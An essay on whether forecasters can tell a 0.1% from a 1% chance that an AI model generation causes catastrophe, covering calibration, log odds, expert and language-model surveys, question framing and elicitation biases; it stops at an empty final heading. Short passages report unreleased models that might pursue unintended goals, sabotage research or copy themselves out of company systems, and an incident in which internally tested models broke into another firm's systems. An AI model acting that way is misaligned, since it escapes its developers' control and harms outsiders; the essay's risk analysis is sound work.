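# Can experts tell a 0.1% from a 1% chance that the next AI model generation causes a catastrophe?

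## What it means to tell one small probability from another

Leading AI companies build their models in generations. A generation runs from a company's decision to train a more capable model, through that model's use, until the next model replaces it. Some researchers fear that a future generation could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Others think the danger is negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites published estimates of existential risk from AI as low as effectively zero and as high as 99%.

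Suppose a company's board will approve a training run only if the risk of catastrophe is below 0.5%. One adviser puts the risk at 0.1%, and another, equally well informed, puts it at 1%. Whether the run should go ahead depends on which of them is right, and the board has to ask whether either could know. Developers tend to describe the risk in words such as "very low", which would fit both figures.

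### Probability for an event that happens at most once

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can do this for the next AI model, because it comes along only once. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises held that probabilities are frequencies in endless sequences of trials, and he accepted that the phrase "probability of death" therefore has no meaning when it refers to one person.

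Most people who put a number on AI risk rely instead on the subjective interpretation, in which a probability measures how confident somebody is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out Bruno de Finetti's classic version, which defines your probability for an event as the price in dollars at which you would think it fair to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. For a ticket that pays $1,000 after a catastrophe, the adviser at 0.1% thinks $1 is a fair price and the adviser at 1% thinks $10 is.

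Tickets of this kind may be worthless because a severe enough catastrophe would leave no one able to collect. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. One solution is to ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone would trade at it. This preserves the definition, but the figure is then no longer based on a market price.

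Telling small probabilities apart also requires a fine enough scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bets for a prize that can be divided into only 100 parts cannot distinguish the probability of a logical contradiction, which is zero, from that of eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which is about 0.4%. An adviser who thinks in whole percentage points has the same problem and would round 0.1%, roughly the chance of ten heads in a row, to zero.

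In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trustworthy model, or by personal judgment. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroid strikes, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For human extinction through AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable cases nor a usable model, and they call estimates based on judgment alone "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to using these estimates in public policy, where a government owes citizens an explanation, but allow that forecasts may help companies with private decisions.

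Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that a word like "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that when a choice is unavoidable, rough expert judgments are all that is available. Both replies seem right, and they give a board a reason to ask its advisers for numbers, but not a reason to think those numbers are accurate to within a factor of ten.

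### Odds, calibration and discrimination

On the ordinary probability scale, 0.1% and 1% are 0.9 percentage points apart, the same distance as 50% and 50.9%. The difference is clearer in odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 10, the log odds are about −3 for 0.1%, −2 for 1%, and −1 for 9%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%, and about 64 times as long as the step from 50% to 50.9%.

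This scale is useful because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a worrying test result is ten times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. An adviser who sees that result should move from 0.1% to about 1%, from 1% to about 9%, or from 50% to about 91%. Psychologists also use log odds to describe how people perceive probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) reviews one model in which perceived log odds are a linear function of the true log odds.

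Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 1% chance, about one in a hundred of them will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are in fact more likely. For small probabilities, this means giving a 1% event a higher probability than a 0.1% event.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell risks apart, or the reverse. Of 20,000 unrelated events, half with a true chance of 0.1% and half with a true chance of 1%, about 110 will happen, or 0.55%. A forecaster who gives every event 0.55% is calibrated but cannot tell the two kinds apart. Another who gives 1% to the rarer events and 10% to the more common ones separates them perfectly but overstates every risk tenfold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*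 mention that one forecaster can even be better calibrated than a rival who gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower probabilities to everything false.

Forecasting contests usually grade people with a single score, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show how to take such a score apart. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The average score then splits as follows:

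average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives every event the same reference probability. In the example with 20,000 events, a forecaster who always answers 0.55% should average about 0.00547. One who correctly assigns 0.1% or 1% to each event should average about 0.00545. Perfectly making the distinction the board cares about improves the score by only 0.00002, so a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score without being able to make it.

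### Belief, accuracy and checking

Asking whether experts can tell 0.1% from 1% runs three questions together:

- **Belief:** does a person hold stable and distinct opinions at 0.1% and at 1%?
- **Accuracy:** do those opinions track reality?
- **Checking:** could anyone else establish that they do?

An adviser might hold a firm opinion at 0.1% and be wrong, or be right in a way that no colleague could ever confirm.

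Psychologists who study judgment make similar distinctions. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes correspondence, which is agreement with what happens, from coherence, which is agreement with the rules of logic and probability. Where researchers cannot apply these standards, they can still check whether a judge treats like cases alike and unlike cases differently. Mellers and colleagues call treating unlike cases differently "discrimination". This is a weaker sense of the word than the one above, because the judge's different answers need not be correct.

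We can't assume that experts distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance even in their own beliefs. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. In 38% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points. Such a difference is modest in the middle of the scale, where moving from 40% to 52% covers about a fifth of the log-odds distance between 0.1% and 1%. At the bottom of the scale, a difference of just one percentage point is larger than the entire gap between 0.1% and 1%.

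People who estimate AI risk sometimes admit to this kind of instability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) attached a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe. He described his relationship to those premises as "unstable, subjective" and asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

It is also hard to keep estimates of such small probabilities coherent. To show how numbers clarify a disagreement, Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These three estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman calls the change a tenfold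 update, so presumably meant one in 100,000 and made an arithmetic error, which is very easy to miss even though it is a factor of 100.

Accuracy and checking are harder still, because one model generation provides so little evidence. If the next model causes no catastrophe, the adviser at 0.1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the adviser at 1% will have given it 99%, so the result barely favours either. A catastrophe would favour the adviser at 1% by a factor of ten, but the board would learn this too late to use it. The remaining evidence is the advisers' record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill on those questions may not carry over. For example, a good record of forecasting elections is not a reason to trust someone's forecast of an alien landing.

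### What a factor of ten adds up to

Both advisers think a catastrophe very unlikely, so the practical difference between their estimates can look slight for one generation. It grows as companies repeat the decision. If each generation carries a risk *p*, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten generations at 1% each, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 9.6%. At 0.1% each, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 1.0%, which is about the risk of a single generation at the higher estimate.

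The 9.6% total for ten generations at 1% each assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends on one shared unknown, such as whether a training method that every developer uses produces models with hidden goals, the generations tend to be safe or unsafe together and the total is lower. In the extreme case, it is no more than 1%. The total also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful if more capable models are more dangerous. A risk that started at 0.1% and doubled with every generation would give about a 72% chance of catastrophe over ten generations.

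Expected deaths scale in the same way. In a world of about 8 billion people, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths. A 0.1% chance of that means more than 800,000 expected deaths per model generation, and a 1% chance means more than 8 million.

### What a decision to train sets in motion

The risk from a new model can begin before its release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use "development" for designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and "deployment" for releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. They note that a structured safety argument could inform the decision to begin a training run as well as the decision to release. Between training and release, a developer's staff usually test the model and use it in their own work. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose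 About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own AI research, and outsiders can see little of this.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by a group that evaluates AI systems, lists ways an unreleased model can do harm. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. The model could do this even during training. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than the later steps. A company can withdraw a public service or stop internal use, but once a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) exist, somebody can steal them.

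AI models have already harmed outsiders before release, though on a scale far below catastrophe. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally, one of them not yet released, broke into parts of another company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that by November people inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to train new models at all.

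A board that approves a training run can still decide later not to release the model, which makes starting less dangerous than committing to release. That option doesn't remove all the risk of starting, so an estimate for the decision to train has to cover training, internal use and any release likely to follow. If the adviser who says 0.1% is considering only the public release and the adviser who says 1% is considering the whole generation, they may not disagree.

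### Whom to ask

Boards, researchers and governments that want such estimates mostly turn to superforecasters or domain experts. Superforecasters earned that title in a series of tournaments, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which thousands of people predicted world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a set date. Each year the organizers gave the title to the most accurate 2%. Mellers and colleagues describe them as generalists from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography. None was a subject-matter expert, because the questions covered too many subjects for anyone to master.

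Domain experts on AI risk build the models or study their dangers. They know much more than superforecasters about how a model might fail, but knowing a subject well does not reliably make someone good at forecasting it. In the research that Mellers and colleagues summarize, experts predict better when their work gives them clear, regular feedback and many chances to learn. Weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers have both, and are well calibrated in their own domains. Superforecasters had these conditions for questions that mostly resolved within two years, and AI researchers have them for much of what their models do from day to day, but neither group has had them for AI catastrophes.

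## Fixing the event and the period before asking for a number

In 2026, three research projects published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Their figures for roughly the next five years run from less than 1% to more than 20%. Much of the gap comes from the projects asking about different harms, over different periods and under different assumptions, rather than from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

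### One word for several events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who give forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. By its definition, a catastrophe happens if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, counting only people who were already alive when the five years began. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

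The same survey also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts' figure is 31 times the one they gave for the larger catastrophe, and since the panel and deadline were the same, the difference comes from the choice of event.

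The second project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

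"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the toll in LEAP's larger catastrophe. Assuming no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by September 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

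Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions", but $100 billion in losses would also have met the definition of a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Readers cannot add up the 24 figures to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that chance.

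The two panels' estimates are much closer when the events are more alike. LEAP's experts gave the smaller disaster, which has the same $100 billion threshold, a chance of roughly 16% to 25% by 2031, in the same range as the highest Delphi figures. Where it falls between 16% and 25% depends on whether their answer for 2031 assumes that the disaster happens by 2050.

Part of the gap may also come from whom the projects asked and how they summarized the answers. Saeri and colleagues accepted volunteers, who may worry more than other experts, and they reported means, whereas LEAP reports medians. A few high answers can pull a mean far above the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their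 median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

The third project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), collects forecasts from language models. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the best language models now do about as well as professional forecasters in tournaments. Each week, each AIRO model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). On September 10, 2026, the median forecast of four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) was a 0.01% chance that, within 12 months, AI would be the proximate (most direct) cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with individual forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

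Kauk asked 241 language models the same question that the AI researchers had answered. The question has no deadline, and the models' median answer was 10%. That is about 20 times AIRO's figure for 2030, but close to the 12.3% that AIRO's models gave for 2100. The two questions still cover different events, because humanity could lose control of its future without mass deaths.

| Source | Harm | Period | Estimate |
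|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm | September 2025 to September 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks (mean) |
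| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | At least 10% of humanity killed | By the end of 2030 | 0.47% (median) |
| Kauk, language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 10% (median) |

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk differently, by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). A developer who puts catastrophic risk below 1% is making a much stronger claim under this definition than under LEAP's.

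### Agreeing on the danger but not on the future

Experts can agree on the event and still assume different rates of AI progress. LEAP asked about its larger catastrophe in two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave the catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 in the slow scenario and a 1% chance in the rapid one. The institute says rapid progress raises the chance roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

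These figures are close to the two advisers' 0.1% and 1%. Suppose both advisers accept LEAP's figures, but one thinks rapid progress 90% likely and the other 10% likely, with slow progress as the only alternative. Their overall estimates by 2030 are then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.08% = 0.91%

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.17%

The advisers' estimates differ by a factor of five, although they agree completely on how dangerous each kind of AI would be. They disagree about the speed of progress, which is much easier to check than the risk of catastrophe. The board could reduce this disagreement by telling both advisers what the planned model is expected to be able to do.

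### Checking the dates against each other

When forecasters answer for several dates, anyone can check whether the answers are consistent. AIRO's 0.01% for the first 12 months leaves 0.46% for the remaining 3.3 years to the end of 2030, which is about 0.14% a year, or 14 times the first year's risk. If the 0.01% is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 9 to 28.

The risk could climb like this. At a steady growth rate, it would have to multiply by about 2.8 every year, which might seem reasonable to someone who expects AI to become far more capable by 2030. Deaths also take time, so a disaster that began in the tenth month might not kill 10% of humanity by the twelfth. But the growth would have to stop after 2030. The risk would have reached about 0.5% a year by the end of that year, whereas AIRO's 6% by 2050 implies an average of only about 0.3% a year over the following two decades.

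AIRO's figures for catastrophes from any cause, 0.04% within 12 months and 1.1% by the end of 2030, give more reason for doubt. Subtracting the AI-caused catastrophes leaves 0.03% and 0.63% for everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. This implies that the yearly risk from everything else is about six times as high after the first year as during it. Medians do not subtract exactly, and AI could worsen other dangers without being the proximate cause. Even so, a sixfold rise is hard to believe, and it seems more likely that the models' estimates for short and long periods are inconsistent.

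LEAP's medians imply that the yearly risk changes much less over time. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, 0.3% is about 0.07% a year, and the further 1.7 percentage points by 2050 are about 0.09% a year. These answers are consistent, but a nearly constant risk is surprising from a panel that thinks the danger depends so much on what AI can do. LEAP's and AIRO's figures for 2030 look similar, but they suggest different risks for the next model.

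### From a calendar forecast to one model generation

The board needs an estimate for one model generation, and neither LEAP nor AIRO gives one. The simplest conversion is to divide a calendar forecast by the number of generations it covers. AIRO's September forecast covers about 4.3 years, to the end of 2030, or about nine generations if a new one arrives every six months. Dividing its 0.47% by nine gives about 0.05% per generation. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − 0.0047)<sup>1/9</sup>, gives almost the same answer because the probabilities are small. LEAP's 0.3% comes to about 0.03% per generation. Both results are below 0.1%, the lower of the two advisers' estimates.

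The result depends heavily on what counts as a generation. With one generation a year, AIRO's forecast comes to about 0.11% per generation. But the forecast covers every developer's models. If four companies each trained nine equally risky generations by the end of 2030, dividing the 0.47% among those 36 models would give about 0.013% each.

An even spread is also wrong if the danger grows with capability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos as a case showing that a single release can change the risks through new capabilities alone, without any flaw in the model. AIRO's forecasts also rise with capability. Each model's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditioned on faster progress over the next six months, set at the 75th percentile of that model's own progress forecast.

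Suppose the risk multiplies by 2.8 every year, the rate AIRO's figures to 2030 would require if growth were steady. Each half-yearly generation is then about 1.7 times as dangerous as the one before. To reach the same total of 0.47%, the first of the nine generations would carry a risk of about 0.003%, the fifth about 0.02% and the ninth about 0.19%. Spreading the total evenly, at 0.05% per generation, overstates the first generation's risk by a factor of about 17 and understates the ninth's by a factor of almost 4. The same calendar forecast can therefore imply a risk of anywhere from 0.003% to 0.11% for the next generation, a wider gap than the one between the two advisers.

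A calendar forecast covers catastrophes only up to a certain date, but a model can do harm long after its successor has replaced it. For example, thieves might copy a model in 2029 and first use it in an attack in 2032. The board that approved the model would want its estimate to include that attack, but a forecast that ends in 2030 leaves it out.

### Attributing a disaster to one model

Even after a catastrophe, people might disagree about whether AI caused it and, if so, which model did. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record what AI contributed. They also expect it to get harder to establish what attackers could do without AI, because AI is becoming part of attacks in ways that are not obvious.

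LEAP's experts had the same problem. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but attribute different shares of them to AI.

AIRO narrows the question by requiring AI to be the proximate cause, which could exclude a nuclear war that human leaders started after AI-generated disinformation misled them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which bases its risk thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, this means that if either of two companies' models could have helped the same attacker, neither company would have to count the attack, because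 neither model uniquely enabled it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds the case of several models failing together, where blaming a single model may make no sense.

For a decision to train, the most useful quantity is the difference that training makes:

added risk = P(catastrophe if the company trains the model) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company's model plays an essential part in a catastrophe, but in nine out of ten such cases a rival's model would otherwise have played the same part. If training the model has no other effect on the risk, it raises the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points. Two advisers could answer 1% and 0.1% and both be right, if the first is estimating the chance that the model is involved and the second is estimating how much training it adds to the risk.

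If companies use only the difference, several rivals in this position can each truthfully report that their own model adds little risk, even though most of the risk would disappear if they all stopped. A government deciding on rules for the whole industry should therefore compare the risk if every company trains with the risk if none does.

If the next AI model speeds up work on a later one that causes a catastrophe, the decision to train the next model contributed to that catastrophe. But if each generation's estimate includes disasters that its successors cause, the same disaster is counted several times, and the estimates add up to more than the total risk. An adviser should therefore give a separate figure for the risk that comes through successors.

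### A template for the question

Small choices of wording can greatly change what a forecast covers. "By 2030" could mean by the start or the end of the year, so a forecast made in September 2026 could cover either 3.3 or 4.3 years. LEAP's description of its larger catastrophe, read literally, also includes people who would have died anyway. Nearly 4% of the world's population dies in any five years, so a disaster that killed about another 6% could fit the description.

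Estimates also depend on the safeguards experts assume. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the catastrophe figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. They deliberately described those efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. An adviser who expects such a restriction and one who does not may give different estimates for the same model.

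It is also better not to ask for the two total risks and subtract one from the other. An adviser who thinks the total is 3.0% with the new model and 2.9% without it might round both to 3% and report no difference at all. The board can instead ask how likely the model is to play an essential part in a catastrophe, and then how often the catastrophe would have happened anyway. For a company that plans to start training in January 2027, the question could specify:

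- **Harm:** an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive when it begins, within five years, not counting deaths that would have occurred without it.
- **Period:** the event begins between the start of training and December 31, 2031, whether or not a newer model has replaced this one.
- **Cause:** the event would not have happened as it did without something that this model, or a stolen or modified copy, did or helped a person to do. Harm through successor models goes in a separate estimate.
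- **Counterfactual:** the company does not train the model and keeps using its current one, while its rivals carry on with their plans.
- **Safeguards:** the company applies the measures in an attached list, and governments keep to the laws already in force.

The adviser then answers two questions. If the company trains the model, what is the probability of this harm from this cause in this period? And in what share of those cases would a catastrophe of the same size have happened under the counterfactual?

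## Asking for a small number without distorting it

Two people who hold the same opinion can still answer the questions above with different numbers. Hardly anyone has a figure like 0.1% in mind before being asked, so people work one out on the spot. The layout of the answer form, or another number printed nearby, can change the result by far more than a factor of ten.

### A tournament about human extinction

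In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, 89 of them were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They first forecast alone, then revised their answers in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these teams, so the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts.

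Accuracy on such questions is hard to reward. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described existential risk as a field where feedback comes slowly. Few people would care much about a bonus that arrives in 2100. For the distant questions, the organizers therefore paid people for predicting other participants' answers. They also asked for each person's own belief, without a reward, and mostly reported those beliefs. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

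| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The figures for AI and nuclear war in the experts' column come from specialists in those fields. The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural extinction. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't exaggerate every small probability, since they gave a very low probability where the historical record provides a base rate. That seems fair, although both groups may have relied on the same published estimates.

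*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their records do not settle who is right either.

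Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Since no probability exceeds 100%, that lowest estimate was at most about 1 in 100 billion, roughly the chance of getting 36 or 37 heads in a row with a fair coin.

Two extreme answers are enough to produce a ratio like that, but the experts also disagreed widely. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude (powers of ten). This is a problem for the board because its question is about the next few years. It also makes any single figure for the group depend heavily on the method used to combine the answers.

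### The same people, almost six orders of magnitude lower

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction through AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organizers then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for human extinction was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction through AI it was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%.

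The new form changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. When the organizers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left.

Karger sees two explanations for this. The respondents may be very badly calibrated, or they may have picked the bottom of the list to show that they think the risk is very low. If they did the second, we can't learn much about their beliefs from either 5% or 1 in 15 million, because both are ways of writing "unlikely". Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction through AI and put the chance at around 15%.

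In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), an institute employee gave a personal view that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered opinions, and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. But as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on either group.

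The employee's reasoning is plausible, but an effect can be much smaller than 600,000-fold and still matter. A tenfold shift would account for the whole gap between the adviser at 1% and the adviser at 0.1%. The tournament's participants also saw numbers, because their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts' median was fairly close to that, at 3%, but the superforecasters' median was 0.38% with the same briefing.

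### Small probabilities squeezed together

Nobody can check the graduates' answers about extinction, but researchers can check people's answers about ordinary causes of death. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and other lay people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Botulism, for example, killed about two people a year, but the typical estimate was well over a hundred. Dramatic causes such as tornadoes also got higher estimates than quiet ones such as asthma. Telling people about these biases did not enable them to correct their answers.

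Here too, the number participants were given affected their estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants that about 50,000 people a year die in motor accidents, and told others that about 1,000 die by electrocution. The first group gave higher estimates for the other causes of death. An AI catastrophe is dramatic and, on most accounts, improbable in any one year, so both biases would lead a lay person to overestimate its probability. It is unclear how far this applies to experts.

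Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, looked at distortions like these across many tasks, from estimating the share of black dots in a picture to choosing between gambles. They found that a straight line on the log-odds scale fits them well:

log odds of the judgment = *γ* × log odds of *p* + (1 − *γ*) × log odds of *p*<sub>0</sub>

Here *p* is the true probability and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the one probability that people judge correctly. If the slope *γ* is below 1, judgments bunch around *p*<sub>0</sub>. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 40%, people judge a true 0.1% to be 2.5% and a true 1% to be 7.6%, so the tenfold gap shrinks to threefold.

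An adviser with this distortion would still give the higher number to the likelier event, so the distortion alone harms calibration but not discrimination. It does make discrimination more vulnerable to other errors. Suppose each answer can also be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, depending on the day. A tenfold gap between two answers would shrink to 2.5-fold at worst, so the adviser would still rank the events correctly. If the distortion has already narrowed that gap to threefold, the same errors could erase or reverse it.

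The board has no standard formula for correcting the distortion in its advisers' estimates. Zhang and Maloney found that the slope and crossing point of the distortion change from task to task, and even within one task.

### Decision weights

A better-known formula describes something else. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, studied how much a probability counts when people choose between gambles. They fitted the choices with a weighting function:

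*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*γ*</sup>)<sup>1/*γ*</sup>

For gambles with gains, the typical *γ* was 0.61. For a probability of 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.0603 and the bottom is 1.090, so the weight is 5.5%. For 0.1%, the top is 0.0148 and the bottom is 1.023, so the weight is 1.4%. A tenfold difference in probability therefore becomes only a 3.8-fold difference in weight. For losses, which are closer to the board's problem, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a *γ* of 0.69, which gives weights of 4.0% and 0.84%, a ratio of 4.7.

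These weights are not beliefs, because the experimenters told participants the probabilities. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a prize as if it were worth 5.5% of the prize can still know that the chance is 1%. It would therefore be a mistake to "correct" an adviser's estimate of 5.5% to 1%. The weight for 0.1% is an extrapolation, since the smallest chance in the gambles was 1%.

Decision weights could still distort the estimates if the board asked for betting prices. Suppose the advisers valued money in proportion to its amount, but priced the earlier $1,000 catastrophe ticket as people priced Tversky and Kahneman's gambles. They would offer about $14 for a 0.1% chance and $55 for a 1% chance, instead of $1 and $10. If the board divided these prices by $1,000, it would conclude that the advisers believe the chances are 1.4% and 5.5%. Board members may also apply such weights to the estimates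 they receive, and react to 1% as if it were only four or five times as bad as 0.1%.

### Rare events that nobody has seen

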